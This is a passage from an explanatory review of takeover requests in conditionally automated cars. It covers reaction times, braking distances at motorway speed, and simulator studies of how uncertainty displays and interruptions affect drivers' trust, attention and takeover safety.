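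Experiments often give drivers seven seconds to take over, partly because of an early comparison by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!”*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator at 120 km/h and gave them a visual search task. A car ahead then swerved to reveal a crash in their lane as the takeover request sounded, either 5 or 7 seconds before impact. Drivers first deliberately braked or steered after an average of 2.10 seconds in the 5-second group and 2.89 seconds in the 7-second group. The 7-second group therefore reacted 0.79 seconds later on average, but still had 1.21 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

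### The distances at motorway speed

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres every second. The table applies that speed to times from the studies above, most of which used lower speeds.

| Time | Where it comes from | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | First deliberate input with 5 s of notice (Gold and colleagues) | 76 m |
| 2.7 s | Average of 129 studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 98 m |
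| 5.1 s | Hands on the wheel in a real car (DEKRA) | 184 m |
| 7 s | Common notice in experiments | 253 m |
| 10 s | Notice period in United Nations rules | 361 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest unhurried driver (University of Southampton) | 928 m |

Suppose a broken-down car blocks the lane and the user gets 7 seconds of notice. At 130 km/h, that is 253 metres. The system holds its speed until the user acts. If they brake after 2.1 seconds, 177 metres remain. Stopping from speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Braking at 8 m/s², about the limit for many cars on a dry road, takes 82 metres, so the car stops 95 metres before the obstacle.

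On a slippery road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 163 metres to brake to a stop and ends up 14 metres short of the obstacle. If the user takes 3 seconds to react instead of 2.1, the car hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h. With 10 seconds of notice, the car would stop about 90 metres short of the obstacle even with the 3-second reaction.

The system cannot always give the user 10 seconds' notice. If the vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h, the system has to detect a stationary car from 361 metres away to give that much notice, or slow down early. Gold and colleagues name sensor range as a limit on how much notice a system can give. Rain and spray shorten that range and lengthen the braking distance.

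### Why a fast reaction can still be a bad takeover

Drivers in Gold and colleagues' 5-second group reacted faster than those in the 7-second group, but they drove worse. They braked more often and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of them stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had kept the middle lane empty, so nobody hit anything, but several of these manoeuvres could have caused crashes if a car had been in the blind spot.

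Gold and colleagues also had a small group drive the same route manually. With 5 seconds to respond, drivers taking over from automation reached an average peak acceleration, from braking and steering combined, of 6.8 m/s², compared with 2.9 m/s² for the manual drivers. With 7 seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². Harsh manoeuvres bring the tyres closer to losing their grip and give drivers behind less time to respond. The apparent improvement from 5 to 7 seconds was not statistically significant in groups of 15 and 13 people, but the difference from manual driving was. Two extra seconds therefore did not bring drivers taking over from automation level with those who had been driving all along.

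Measured takeover times depend on what researchers count as taking over. Some measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the driver makes a deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10 per cent. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, measured both. Their 30 participants watched videos in a simulated car that followed another at 80 km/h. After a takeover request, they took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the manual-driving button and another 3.89 seconds to make a deliberate input. Between the two, the car travelled about 86 metres with the automation off and no deliberate input from the driver.

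People took equally long to press the button whether the car in front kept its speed or braked hard. Pressing it seems to be a trained response to the sound, which people make before they know what is happening on the road. The second interval, however, fell from 5.3 seconds when the car in front kept its speed to 2.7 seconds when it braked hardest.

In the 360 trials in which the car in front braked, 12 ended in a collision. Peng and colleagues counted a takeover as high-risk if the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. Each additional second in the second interval, between the button press and the deliberate input, raised the odds of a high-risk takeover by 24 per cent, while the time to press the button had no significant effect. A carmaker that judged its takeover requests by how quickly users pressed the button would therefore miss the delay that predicted risk.

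### What makes users less ready

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which isolates the effect of each one on the average takeover time:

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Request was foreseeable | −0.54 s |
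| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and foreseeable requests are based on five studies or fewer. These figures all concern how quickly users take over, so they provide little information about how well users drive afterwards.

Occupied hands delay a takeover more than occupied eyes do, because moving the arms from a device to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and processing the request. By this measure, the commuter watching a video on a fixed screen is better off than someone holding a tablet. Hua and colleagues cite work suggesting that even 10 seconds may be too short for people who are reading or using a tablet.

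Dense traffic slows the user because there is more to understand. In a 2016 experiment from Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Age made no consistent difference across the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

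Fatigue is harder to measure. A long, uneventful automated drive can make people sleepy even though they have done nothing tiring, which is called passive fatigue. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had participants sit through 20 monotonous minutes before a takeover request, but technical faults left only 33 usable takeovers, too few to settle how much fatigue matters. A non-driving activity might help. Hua and colleagues mention one study in which continuing such an activity seemed to support situation awareness over time, contrary to most other findings. Taking away the commuter's video could therefore leave her drowsy instead of attentive.

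Peng and colleagues found no significant effect of light fog on takeover times or risk, although poor visibility ought to make steps 3 and 4 harder. Their drivers could see 140 metres and were never more than about 90 metres behind the car in front, so the fog hid nothing they needed to see. The results do not cover spray that hides the lorry ahead.

### What an earlier signal would have to add

In most experiments the request and the hazard arrive together, so putting down a phone leaves less time to avoid a crash. An uncertainty signal could let the user take the first few steps before the request. Between 17:27 and 17:33 the commuter could have put down her coffee, sat up and looked at the lorries. She would still have had to decide and act after the chime, but with some idea of what was around her.

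The time saved would probably be modest. The closest figure in Zhang and colleagues' analysis is the 0.54 seconds for foreseeable requests, because it includes cases in which drivers could guess from traffic or weather that a request was coming. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in that time. Putting down a handheld device beforehand might save up to 48 metres. The larger benefit would be a calmer and better-informed manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues' manual drivers, whose peak accelerations were less than half as high, suggest how large that benefit could be. But those drivers had been watching the road all along with their hands on the wheel, so a Level 3 user who glances up at a warning will get only part of it.

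The signal is useful only if it comes early enough. Users need roughly 3 to 5 seconds to get their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and Hua and colleagues estimate that building adequate situation awareness and preparing a manoeuvre takes 6 to 10 seconds. A signal about 10 seconds before the request would therefore give most users time to prepare. The failure predictor that BMW and the Technical University of Munich tested looked 7 seconds ahead, which is close but leaves little margin for slower users.

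An ordinary takeover request can sometimes provide this time by itself. In the test-track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, the request came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach a stationary dummy car. A vehicle in front hid the dummy until the last 3 seconds. All 33 drivers avoided it without harsh braking. Those with 18 seconds of notice swerved more gently than a comparison group who had steered throughout while using adaptive cruise control, while those with 9 seconds swerved slightly harder. Although the speed was at most about 70 km/h and the dummy had been briefly visible earlier, the drivers had finished preparing before they had to respond, and they needed no separate uncertainty signal.

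The same holds for the end of a motorway or a mapped construction site, which the system can announce a minute ahead. The notice can even be long enough for someone lying down to take over. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving during sleep inertia* describes a simulated car that raises the reclined seat automatically and allows 30 seconds for the takeover.

A system can request a takeover that early only if it can determine that one will be necessary. At 17:27 the commuter's car could not, because the spray might have cleared, and a request would then have interrupted her unnecessarily. Liang and colleagues warn that users may take very early requests for false alarms and ignore them, which is dangerous when the next one is real. If a deer suddenly appears on the road, there is no time for a request or an uncertainty signal to help. An uncertainty signal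 before the request could help when conditions worsen over tens of seconds or minutes, and the system can detect that a takeover is becoming more likely but cannot yet determine that it is unavoidable.

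## How knowing the uncertainty changes trust, attention and takeovers

An uncertainty signal can make a takeover safer only if it changes what the user does before the request. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, set out how this could happen. Suppose that at 17:27 the commuter's dashboard shows that the system has become less certain. She trusts the system less for the moment, so she looks up from her video more often and already knows where the lorries are when the chime sounds. As a chain, the idea looks like this:

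uncertainty signal → adjusted trust → attention to the road → situation awareness → safer takeover

Any of these steps can fail. The commuter might see the signal but decide that the car will cope. She might look up without taking in what the lorries are doing, or know exactly where they are and still brake too hard. An experiment that only compares takeovers with and without a display can show that the display helped, but not that it helped through these steps.

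A display can also affect attention without first changing trust. Psychologists distinguish attention that people direct according to their goals and beliefs from attention that a flash or a noise captures. Trust influences the first kind, but a flashing display could draw the commuter's eyes away from the video whatever she thinks of the system.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

John Lee and Katrina See, in a 2004 review of trust in automation, named three qualities of well-placed trust, which Kunze and colleagues adopt:

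- Calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the system can do.
- Resolution is how much the user's trust changes when the system's capability changes.
- Specificity is how well the user separates one part or function of the system from another.

Suppose a system gets through 99 per cent of five-minute stretches in clear weather without needing the user, but only 80 per cent in heavy spray, and that the car spends equal time in both. Three users might rate their trust as follows:

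| User | Trust in clear weather | Trust in spray | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | About right on average, but no resolution |
| B | 70% | 40% | High resolution, but too little trust in both |
| C | 99% | 80% | Well calibrated in both |

User A would watch a video as intently in the spray as in sunshine. User B would be ready for the takeover but would get little benefit from Level 3 on the rest of the drive.

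Users need to judge each function separately when a system is good at one and poor at another. They might reasonably trust a car to keep its lane in fog but not to spot a stationary vehicle. A single uncertainty display for the whole system cannot show them this difference.

Only part of a person's trust can change during a drive. In their 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir distinguish trust that comes from someone's personality, trust that depends on the situation, and trust based on what they have learned about a system. An uncertainty signal mainly affects the part of learned trust that changes while the car is driving.

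Researchers rarely measure calibration directly. They more often judge it from behaviour, as *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) explains. For example, they might call drivers well calibrated if the drivers get ready to drive when expecting a takeover request. This is sensible, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap between trust and capability.

### Complacency

Users who trust a system too much may become complacent. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency in 2010 as an active shift of attention from the automation to other tasks when people have a lot to do. Kunze and colleagues cite several experiments in which complacency was especially strong with highly automated systems that failed only once. People often start with high trust, and the longer the system runs without a fault, the more justified that trust seems.

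A Level 3 system is likely to produce this pattern, but looking away from the road is not complacent in itself, because Level 3 users are allowed to do so. The danger is that they keep looking away just as much when a takeover has become likely.

Even a user with well-calibrated trust can miss a dangerous change in the traffic if she checks only occasionally. Suppose the commuter looks up for one second every 20 seconds, and the change lasts 5 seconds. If it is equally likely to begin at any moment, it will overlap with one of her glances only about 30 per cent of the time. Kunze and colleagues therefore argue that the system should also draw the user's attention when the situation becomes critical, but not so often that people start to ignore it.

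### A heartbeat display in the fog

To test the chain, Kunze and colleagues put 34 volunteers, with an average age of 31, in a driving simulator at Loughborough University. The simulator was a fixed Land Rover cockpit facing three screens. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) for 20 minutes, changing lanes and overtaking. Meanwhile, the participants searched for a blue letter or an S among other letters on a tablet fixed to the centre console.

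Fog represented uncertainty because its droplets scatter the pulses of laser sensors. Visibility changed in four steps between 1,006 and 91 metres. For half the participants, the instrument panel displayed an animated heartbeat and its rate in beats per minute. The rate was 50 in the clearest conditions and rose to 140 in the thickest fog. The panel turned red for half a second whenever the rate increased. The other 17 participants drove through the same fog without the display.

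Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat to show uncertainty because a person's pulse rises under stress. Earlier researchers had used a drawing of an uncertain face, but a face is poor at showing several levels of it because small changes in expression are hard to tell apart.

Each participant got one takeover request, after 40 seconds in the thickest fog. A stopped car was 7 seconds ahead in their lane, and another car was overtaking on the right at 89 mph, so they could not safely change lanes at once. The automation switched off as soon as the request sounded, according to *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment. All participants had first practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres and a takeover request.

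### From the signal to trust

At several points in the drive, the experimenter asked participants how much they trusted the system to drive safely, as a percentage. In the group with the display, average trust was 77 per cent when visibility was 1,006 metres, 63 per cent at 701 metres and 43 per cent at 396 metres. In the group without it, trust hardly changed with the fog.

This is good evidence that the display improved the resolution of trust. Kunze and colleagues conclude that it also improved calibration, but that is harder to establish. The simulated system drove without error until the request, and nobody had worked out how likely it was to fail at each level of fog, so an average of 43 per cent could have been too low, too high or correct. Participants could also see the heart rate as a number when they answered, and some may have converted it into a percentage without becoming any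 less willing to rely on the car.

An uncertainty signal does not necessarily lower trust overall. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested the uncertain face, which appeared in the instrument panel in unclear situations. Participants did other tasks in a simulator while a highly automated system drove with varying reliability. Those who had the face were more aware that the automation could fail, yet they gave it higher trust ratings and accepted it more readily than those without it. Kunze and colleagues did not find this extra trust with the heartbeat, even in clear conditions.

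If a car doesn't signal its uncertainty, people may learn about a weakness only when something goes wrong. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car with no uncertainty display. During each drive of about 15 minutes, participants could watch YouTube on a tablet and rated their trust eight times on a scale from 1 to 7. In one drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive.

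Immediately after the first swerve, trust ratings fell from their previous value by an average of 31 per cent when the failure came early and 35 per cent when it came late. The difference was not significant. Ebinger and colleagues followed recovery in the early-failure group, where trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended. It kept rising over the next few ratings and recovered fully. Participants watched the road more after the failure, then went back to the video.

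In this experiment, trust fell only after the car had left its lane. An uncertainty signal could lower trust before that happens. The participants' trust later recovered, but a few minutes of normal driving could not show them whether the cause of the swerves had gone. They were right to trust the car again if it had, but would have been wrong if a sensor had still been faulty.

Ebinger and colleagues regard the slow recovery of trust as a drawback because people get less use from the automation in the meantime. Information given in advance may help. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022) cites a study in which telling people the probability of a malfunction before the drive prevented the temporary drop in trust. However, this was general information about the system, not a signal that changed with the traffic situation.

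### From trust to attention

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where Kunze and colleagues' participants looked in the last 80 seconds before the takeover request, the first half of which was clear and the second half in the thickest fog. People without the display divided their attention similarly in both halves. In the fog, those with the display spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road, 7 points more looking at the display and 22 points less looking at the search task. They also completed fewer search tasks as the fog thickened, while the other group kept the same pace.

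Behaviour clearly changed, but it is less clear that trust caused the change. Across both groups, each extra percentage point of trust went with 0.064 more search tasks a minute. As visibility fell from 1,006 to 396 metres, the display group's trust fell by 34 points, which would correspond to about 2 fewer tasks a minute. The fall estimated from the statistical model was about 7 tasks a minute. This comparison is rough, because a single question measures trust imprecisely and the 0.064 comes from both groups together. Still, the red flash or the rising number may have made people look up directly, without first lowering their trust.

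In a 2013 experiment, Tove Helldin and colleagues showed drivers seven bars in the instrument panel, each standing for one level of uncertainty. According to Kunze and colleagues, people with the bars could spend longer looking away from the road than people without them, and they still took over faster.

The two results are compatible if people relax when the display shows low uncertainty and look up when it shows high uncertainty. The total time spent watching the road could then rise or fall, depending on how much of the drive is difficult. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, however, people with the display did fewer search tasks even in the clearest conditions, so they did not gain the extra freedom to look away from the road that Helldin and colleagues' participants had.

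People can also respond to risk without any display. In another part of their experiment, Ebinger and colleagues compared a sunny drive with a riskier one with heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. Participants also believed that half their pay depended on how well the riskier drive went. Their average trust fell from 5.7 in the sunny drive to 3.8 out of 7 in the riskier one, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42 to 27 per cent. They took manual control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3.

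Ebinger and colleagues' participants responded to risk far more than Kunze and colleagues' participants without a display responded to fog. The rain, the swerves and the threat of losing money came together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Ebinger and colleagues also told their participants that they remained responsible for safety, a heavier duty than SAE gives a Level 3 user. The swerves are a plausible explanation because they showed directly that the car was having trouble, whereas the car in Kunze and colleagues' study drove as smoothly in fog as it had before.

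An explicit signal is therefore likely to add the most when a system is less certain but its driving still feels normal, as during the commuter's six minutes of spray.

Results from Level 2 cars suggest that the effect on attention also depends on the setting. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) compared a basic visual display with one that indicated the automation's limits through several senses. Over three simulator sessions, the multisensory display led to more appropriate attention and trust and made drivers more aware of the car's mode, but only in some contexts. Level 2 drivers must watch the road throughout, so they have less to gain from a reminder to look up than a Level 3 user watching a video.

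### From attention to situation awareness

Midway through the Loughborough drive, Kunze and colleagues froze the simulation without warning, blanked the screens and asked participants four questions. The traffic at that moment resembled the traffic in the later emergency, but without the stopped car.

| Question | Correct without display | Correct with display |
|---|---|---|
| Which lane are you in? | 47% | 76% |
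| Are there other vehicles around you? | 59% | 88% |
| Where are they? | 41% | 53% |
| What is the relative speed of the closest one? | 47% | 53% |

The display group did better on every question, and the overall difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.037). If the display had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than 4 out of 100 experiments.

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test treats the 136 answers as if each came from a different person, but they came from only 34 people, 17 in each group. Someone who did not know a car was nearby would probably also get its position and speed wrong, so the answers provide less independent evidence than the test assumes.

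The differences were also largest for the two simplest questions. Knowing that a car is nearby is only the first level of situation awareness. On relative speed, which matters more for predicting what will happen next, the display group had one more correct answer than the other group. None of the questions tested prediction itself.

Drivers can look at the road without understanding it, as an experiment at the University of Leeds illustrates. *Are you in the loop?* (Louw and Merat, 2017) tested 60 drivers, in four groups of 15, with a simulated Level 2 system. One group had a clear view throughout. For the others, a grey filter hid the road partly or completely for 90 seconds at a time while the car drove itself, and one of these groups also answered quiz questions shown on top of the filter. The view then cleared, a short tone sounded, and a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to flashing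 yellow to show that the automation was uncertain. Three seconds later, the car in front braked hard, sped up or changed lane, and the drivers had to decide for themselves whether to intervene.

During those three seconds, the spread of the drivers' gaze did not differ significantly between the four groups, so even people who had not been able to see the road were soon scanning it like the others. But the sideways spread of the drivers' gaze rose from 4.0 degrees the first time the car in front braked hard to 6.8 degrees the second time. Louw and Merat suggest that the drivers had learned to check the next lane in case they needed to change into it. So even if a signal gets people to look up the first time they encounter it, knowing what to look for takes practice.

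Kunze and colleagues list this experiment among those that indicate benefits from communicating uncertainty. The experiment does not test for those benefits, because every group got the alert at the moment the view cleared. A group whose view cleared without an alert might have looked at the road just as quickly.

### From awareness to a safer takeover

When the takeover request finally came at Loughborough, people with the display kept further from a collision:

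| Measure after the request | Without display | With display | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | No |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | Yes (*p* = 0.032) |
| Peak lateral acceleration, journal article | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | Yes (*p* = 0.010) |
| Peak lateral acceleration, thesis | 2.28 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² | No |

The minimum time to collision is the most important of these results. Without the display, the average was only just above 1.5 seconds, the threshold below which Peng and colleagues counted a takeover as high-risk. The gain of 1.12 seconds with the display corresponds to 35 metres at 70 mph.

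The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the averages and the spread within each group, runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, so the true benefit could be negligible or nearly twice the measured one. Kunze and colleagues also found no significant difference in peak braking or acceleration. The result for time to collision would not pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which would require *p* to be below 0.0125 with four measures.

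The two accounts of the experiment give different values for lateral acceleration, which measures how sharply people swerved. Kunze explains in the thesis that some values were unrelated to avoiding the stopped car. For instance, one peak came 15 seconds after the request, when the car had already passed the obstacle. Removing late peaks would normally lower a group's average, but the display group's average rose from 1.64 to 2.02 m/s². The claim that the display led to gentler steering is therefore doubtful.

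Reaction time did not improve much, probably because both groups reacted to the same sound. The display could help more with what people did next. The time-to-collision measure fits this explanation. For people who changed lanes to avoid the stopped car, the researchers recorded the value when the lane change began, so a higher value means the person started the manoeuvre earlier.

The fog limited how early anyone could do so. At 70 mph, a car travels 219 metres in 7 seconds, but visibility before the request was only 91 metres. If the fog stayed that thick and the driver did not slow down, the stopped car would have come into view about 2.9 seconds before impact. The display group's average of 2.77 seconds is close to that limit. Drivers in that group may have been looking at the right part of the road when the car appeared, while the others needed another second.

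Beller and colleagues also found a longer time to collision when the automation failed, and Helldin and colleagues found faster takeovers. Three simulator experiments with different displays thus found benefits, though not all on the same measure. Beller and colleagues' participants each experienced several failures, which gives more data per person but also makes people expect failures.

None of this proves that situation awareness made the takeovers safer. The participants with the display may also have had a hand free or their body turned towards the wheel. The link has some separate support from Liang and colleagues, who found that more aware drivers responded faster. But spare capacity predicted takeover quality better than situation awareness did, and a display that takes effort to watch could use up some of that capacity.

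### The effort of watching the display

Participants who had the heartbeat display reported more effort, rating it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 3.7 in the group without it. The other five workload ratings, including frustration, did not differ significantly, and neither did the participants' own heart rates. In interviews afterwards, participants complained that they had to keep checking the display for changes.

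Some of this effort brought little benefit. Even in the clearest conditions, the display group completed an estimated 4 to 5 fewer search tasks a minute than the other group. During the final 80 seconds, they also glanced at the road or the instruments more often, by about 10 glances a minute in the clear half and about 23 in the fog.

In the 40 seconds before the takeover request, people looked at the uncertainty display for 12 per cent of the time, or 4.8 seconds, during which they could not watch the road. The trade-off was still favourable overall, because the share of time they spent looking at the road grew three times as much as the share spent on the display. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up this effort on long drives in which the system performs safely, and they recommend signals that people can notice without looking straight at them.

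### What fog in a simulator can test

Fog has an advantage as a stand-in for uncertainty because both groups could see it, while only one had the display. The group without the display could have noticed that conditions were getting worse, yet their trust and behaviour hardly changed, so the display must have added something to what people could see for themselves. It may have shown them that fog was a problem for the system, or reminded them to look up.

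But fog also makes the signal unusually easy to understand, because a person who sees the heart rate rise can look up and find an obvious explanation. Other causes, such as a gradually failing sensor or an object the software cannot classify, may leave nothing for the user to see. People might look at an ordinary road, conclude that the display is wrong and return to their video. The Loughborough experiment included only fog, and Kunze and colleagues note that results could differ with unclear lane markings, heavy traffic or other weather.

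The heartbeat was also more accurate than a real display could be. The simulator calculated it directly from the visibility, so it never missed a change in the fog or gave a false alarm. A car on the road would have to estimate its uncertainty, and all the failure predictors tested so far make both kinds of error. The results therefore show what a signal might achieve if cars could make these estimates without error.

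All participants encountered the fog in the same order. Kunze and colleagues placed the takeover request near the end because they expected people to be most complacent by then, which may make the display look more useful than it would be on an average drive. Simulated fog on flat screens may also affect people less than fog around a real car, which could partly explain why the group without the display ignored it.

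The displayed heart rate reached its maximum 40 seconds before the takeover request, so the display group had 40 seconds to get ready, while the other group had only the final 7. An ordinary message to look at the road, or an earlier takeover request, might have worked just as well. A third group given such a message would have shown whether information about uncertainty has any value beyond the extra notice.

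### Feeling prepared and driving well

People who get an early signal also say they feel better prepared. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025; Lars Kunze, not the Kunze of the heartbeat study) ran an online study in which 60 people experienced simulated takeover alerts in different traffic and during different non-driving activities. In some scenarios, a preparatory alert came before the takeover request.

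With the preparatory alert, participants felt better prepared and gave higher ratings to the notice they had and the effectiveness of the alerts. They also understood the reason for the request better and found its timing more appropriate. The alert weakened the influence of trust, fatigue and stress on the results. Switching from a very distracting activity remained difficult, and the alert helped only modestly.

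These ratings are not evidence of safer driving. The design almost guarantees a higher score for notice, because an alert before the request does give people more notice. Feeling prepared may encourage someone to put down a phone, but it may also make them overconfident. Ratings can also differ from driving performance. In the Loughborough results, people with the display kept further from the stopped car than people without it, but did not rate their own performance higher on the workload questionnaire (5.0 out of 7 with the display and 5.3 without, not a significant difference).

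A signal that helps on average may still not help everyone. *Is the Efficacy of Uncertainty Communication Dependent on the Individual?* (2025), a three-page preliminary analysis, raises this question. The Loughborough trust ratings are a reason to pursue it, because their standard deviation in the display group rose from 15 percentage points at 1,006 metres of visibility to 25 at 396 metres. People who saw the same heart rate thus disagreed more about how far to trust the car when the system was less certain. Someone whose trust stayed high might have carried on with the search task and been the least prepared for a takeover.

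## Which forms of signal users notice and which they ignore

The heartbeat display worked partly because people kept checking it, which they found tiring. Kunze expects users who are busy with something else to miss changes in any signal they have to look at directly. A commuter watching a film might never see such a warning, or she might see it, understand it and carry on watching. Roughly the second happened in an experiment with 215 people in a simulated Level 3 car.

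### Five design choices

A carmaker that wants to signal uncertainty has at least five choices to make:

- Continuous or threshold: a bar can grow and shrink with every change in uncertainty, or a signal can stay off until uncertainty passes a set value.
- Focal or peripheral: the commuter has to look straight at a number to read it, but she can notice a strip of light turning red from the corner of her eye.
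- Visual, audible or felt: the film already occupies her eyes and ears, but not her sense of touch.
- Whole-system or function-specific: one signal can cover everything, or separate signals can tell her that the steering is in doubt and the braking is not.
- Advice or interruption: the car can suggest that she look up, or it can take the film away.

In 2002, McFarlane classified interruptions into four types. An "immediate" interruption comes without warning. In a "negotiated" one, the system suggests an interruption and the user decides whether to accept it. In a "mediated" one, the system announces the interruption and then imposes it. A "scheduled" interruption comes at regular intervals, whatever is happening.

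### Telling one level from another

A continuous signal carries the most information, but people may not take much of it in. *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues, 2018) tested a strip of 30 lights mounted above a tablet in a driving simulator. The strip could take any shade from red (unreliable) to green (reliable) and changed every second. Twenty people solved sums and memorised letters on the tablet while the car overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road. They had to notice and step in when the car failed to detect oncoming traffic or waited for traffic that was not there, which is more than a Level 3 user has to do.

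In interviews afterwards, 70 per cent said they found it hard to tell the shades apart. They saw only red, yellow and green. They took yellow as a warning and red as an urgent demand to take over, although it was not a takeover request. A real car would have to keep the uncertainty display clearly separate from takeover requests, or users might grab the wheel without being asked, or wait for a request they thought they had already seen.

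The strip's position just above the tablet did not help much. One participant said it was easier to look directly at the road. Participants also said they had trusted the car more while the strip was in its reddish range, although red should have had the opposite effect. For long stretches the colour was unrelated to how well the car was driving, which may have taught people to disregard it. Faltaous and colleagues report only what people said, not where they looked or how they drove.

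Most participants wanted to be told about the system's reliability only in risky situations, in effect when risk passes a threshold. The recommended design uses a few clearly different colours instead of a continuous range.

Colour also did best in a comparison of 11 visual features. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) showed 46 people pictures of a road overlaid with graphics, as a windscreen display might show them. For each feature, such as hue, size or flashing speed, participants ranked three pictures by urgency. Half judged graphics about steering and half judged graphics about speed.

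People sorted three pictures, and the score is the share of the three possible pairs they put in the expected order. Random sorting would average 0.5. Hue, running from blue through purple to red, scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed. Changing the position of the steering graphic, so that the lane looked wider or narrower, scored only 0.57. People also liked hue best, with average ratings of 83 and 79 out of 100, while no other feature got more than 68.

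The participants sat at a monitor with nothing else to do and could compare the three levels side by side, whereas in a car they would see one level at a time. A more basic problem was that people in the pilot tests struggled with the ideas of "uncertainty" and "reliability", so Kunze and colleagues asked about "urgency" instead. A dashboard message that the system is "uncertain" may puzzle users for the same reason.

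### Interrupting the video

Gerber and colleagues built a display around this preference for colour and animation, and tested whether it would make people look up from something entertaining. Their 215 participants, aged 20 to 76, sat in a car body surrounded by screens at Queensland University of Technology. They watched a 14-minute film of a drive on local roads, from the inner city along a highway to the suburbs. A partly transparent window in their view of the road imitated a head-up display and played 13 one-minute documentaries.

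A researcher had driven the car manually to make the film, so the display had no automated system's confidence to show. Instead, 18 specialists in fields such as engineering, psychology and road safety watched the film and used a mouse wheel to rate every moment from 0 (stable) to 9 (unstable). Each chose one aspect to rate, with five rating the stability of the surroundings, four the difficulty for a machine's sensors, four the difficulty of a machine's decisions and five the difficulty of a human driver's decisions. Gerber and colleagues rescaled the ratings, averaged them into a single curve and cut off its extremes. The curve was low while the car waited at a red light, and high when it merged across several lanes and when a pedestrian near the end seemed about to step into the road without looking.

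The curve is a reasonable guide to where the drive was difficult, but only 8 of the 18 specialists rated anything about the machine. The specialists could also see hazards that a real system might overlook, so the signal had no silent failures.

The researchers divided participants into four groups:

- The first had the video and no signal.
- The "display" group also had wing-shaped bars beside the video, which grew, moved and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose.
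- In the "interruption" group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture whenever the curve rose above 0.555 on its rescaled range. The sound continued, and the picture came back when uncertainty fell.
- The "combination" group had both the bars and the interruptions.

In McFarlane's terms, the bars alone are a negotiated interruption, the vanishing picture is an immediate one, and the combination is a mediated one, because the bars show that the picture is about to vanish.

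An eye-tracking camera recorded usable data for 209 people. The table gives the average time each group spent looking at the video window. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Group | Whole drive | Uncertainty below the threshold | Uncertainty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s | 44 s |
| Display | 512 s | 465 s | 46 s |
| Interruption | 376 s | 352 s | 25 s |
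| Combination | 355 s | 332 s | 23 s |

The bars alone did not get people to watch the road. The display group looked at the video for 39 seconds longer than the video-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more). Even while the bars were red, the display group looked at the video for as long as the video-only group did.

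Interruptions cut the time by 97 seconds, or by 119 seconds when combined with the bars. Part of each reduction is trivial, because there was no picture to watch during an interruption. But about four-fifths of each came while the video was playing, so people must have kept looking away after the picture returned. This lasting effect is only just statistically significant for interruptions alone (*p* = 0.049) and clearer for the combination (*p* = 0.007).

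### Echoes of an interruption

After the video resumed, people in both interruption groups kept glancing up at the road, often at the same moments as each other. Gerber and colleagues call these glances "echoes". The echoes were easiest to see on the highway, where interruptions were rare, and did not appear in either group without interruptions.

"Check environment" may have reminded people of their duty to stay ready. Or people who have just switched from one task to another may tend to alternate between the two for a while. In a 2014 experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers whose automation switched off at predictable times looked at the road more often once it was back on. The echoes may share their timing because a change of scene in the documentaries gives everybody the same opportunity to look away. That can't be the whole explanation, since the video-only group watched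 the same clips at the same points in the drive.

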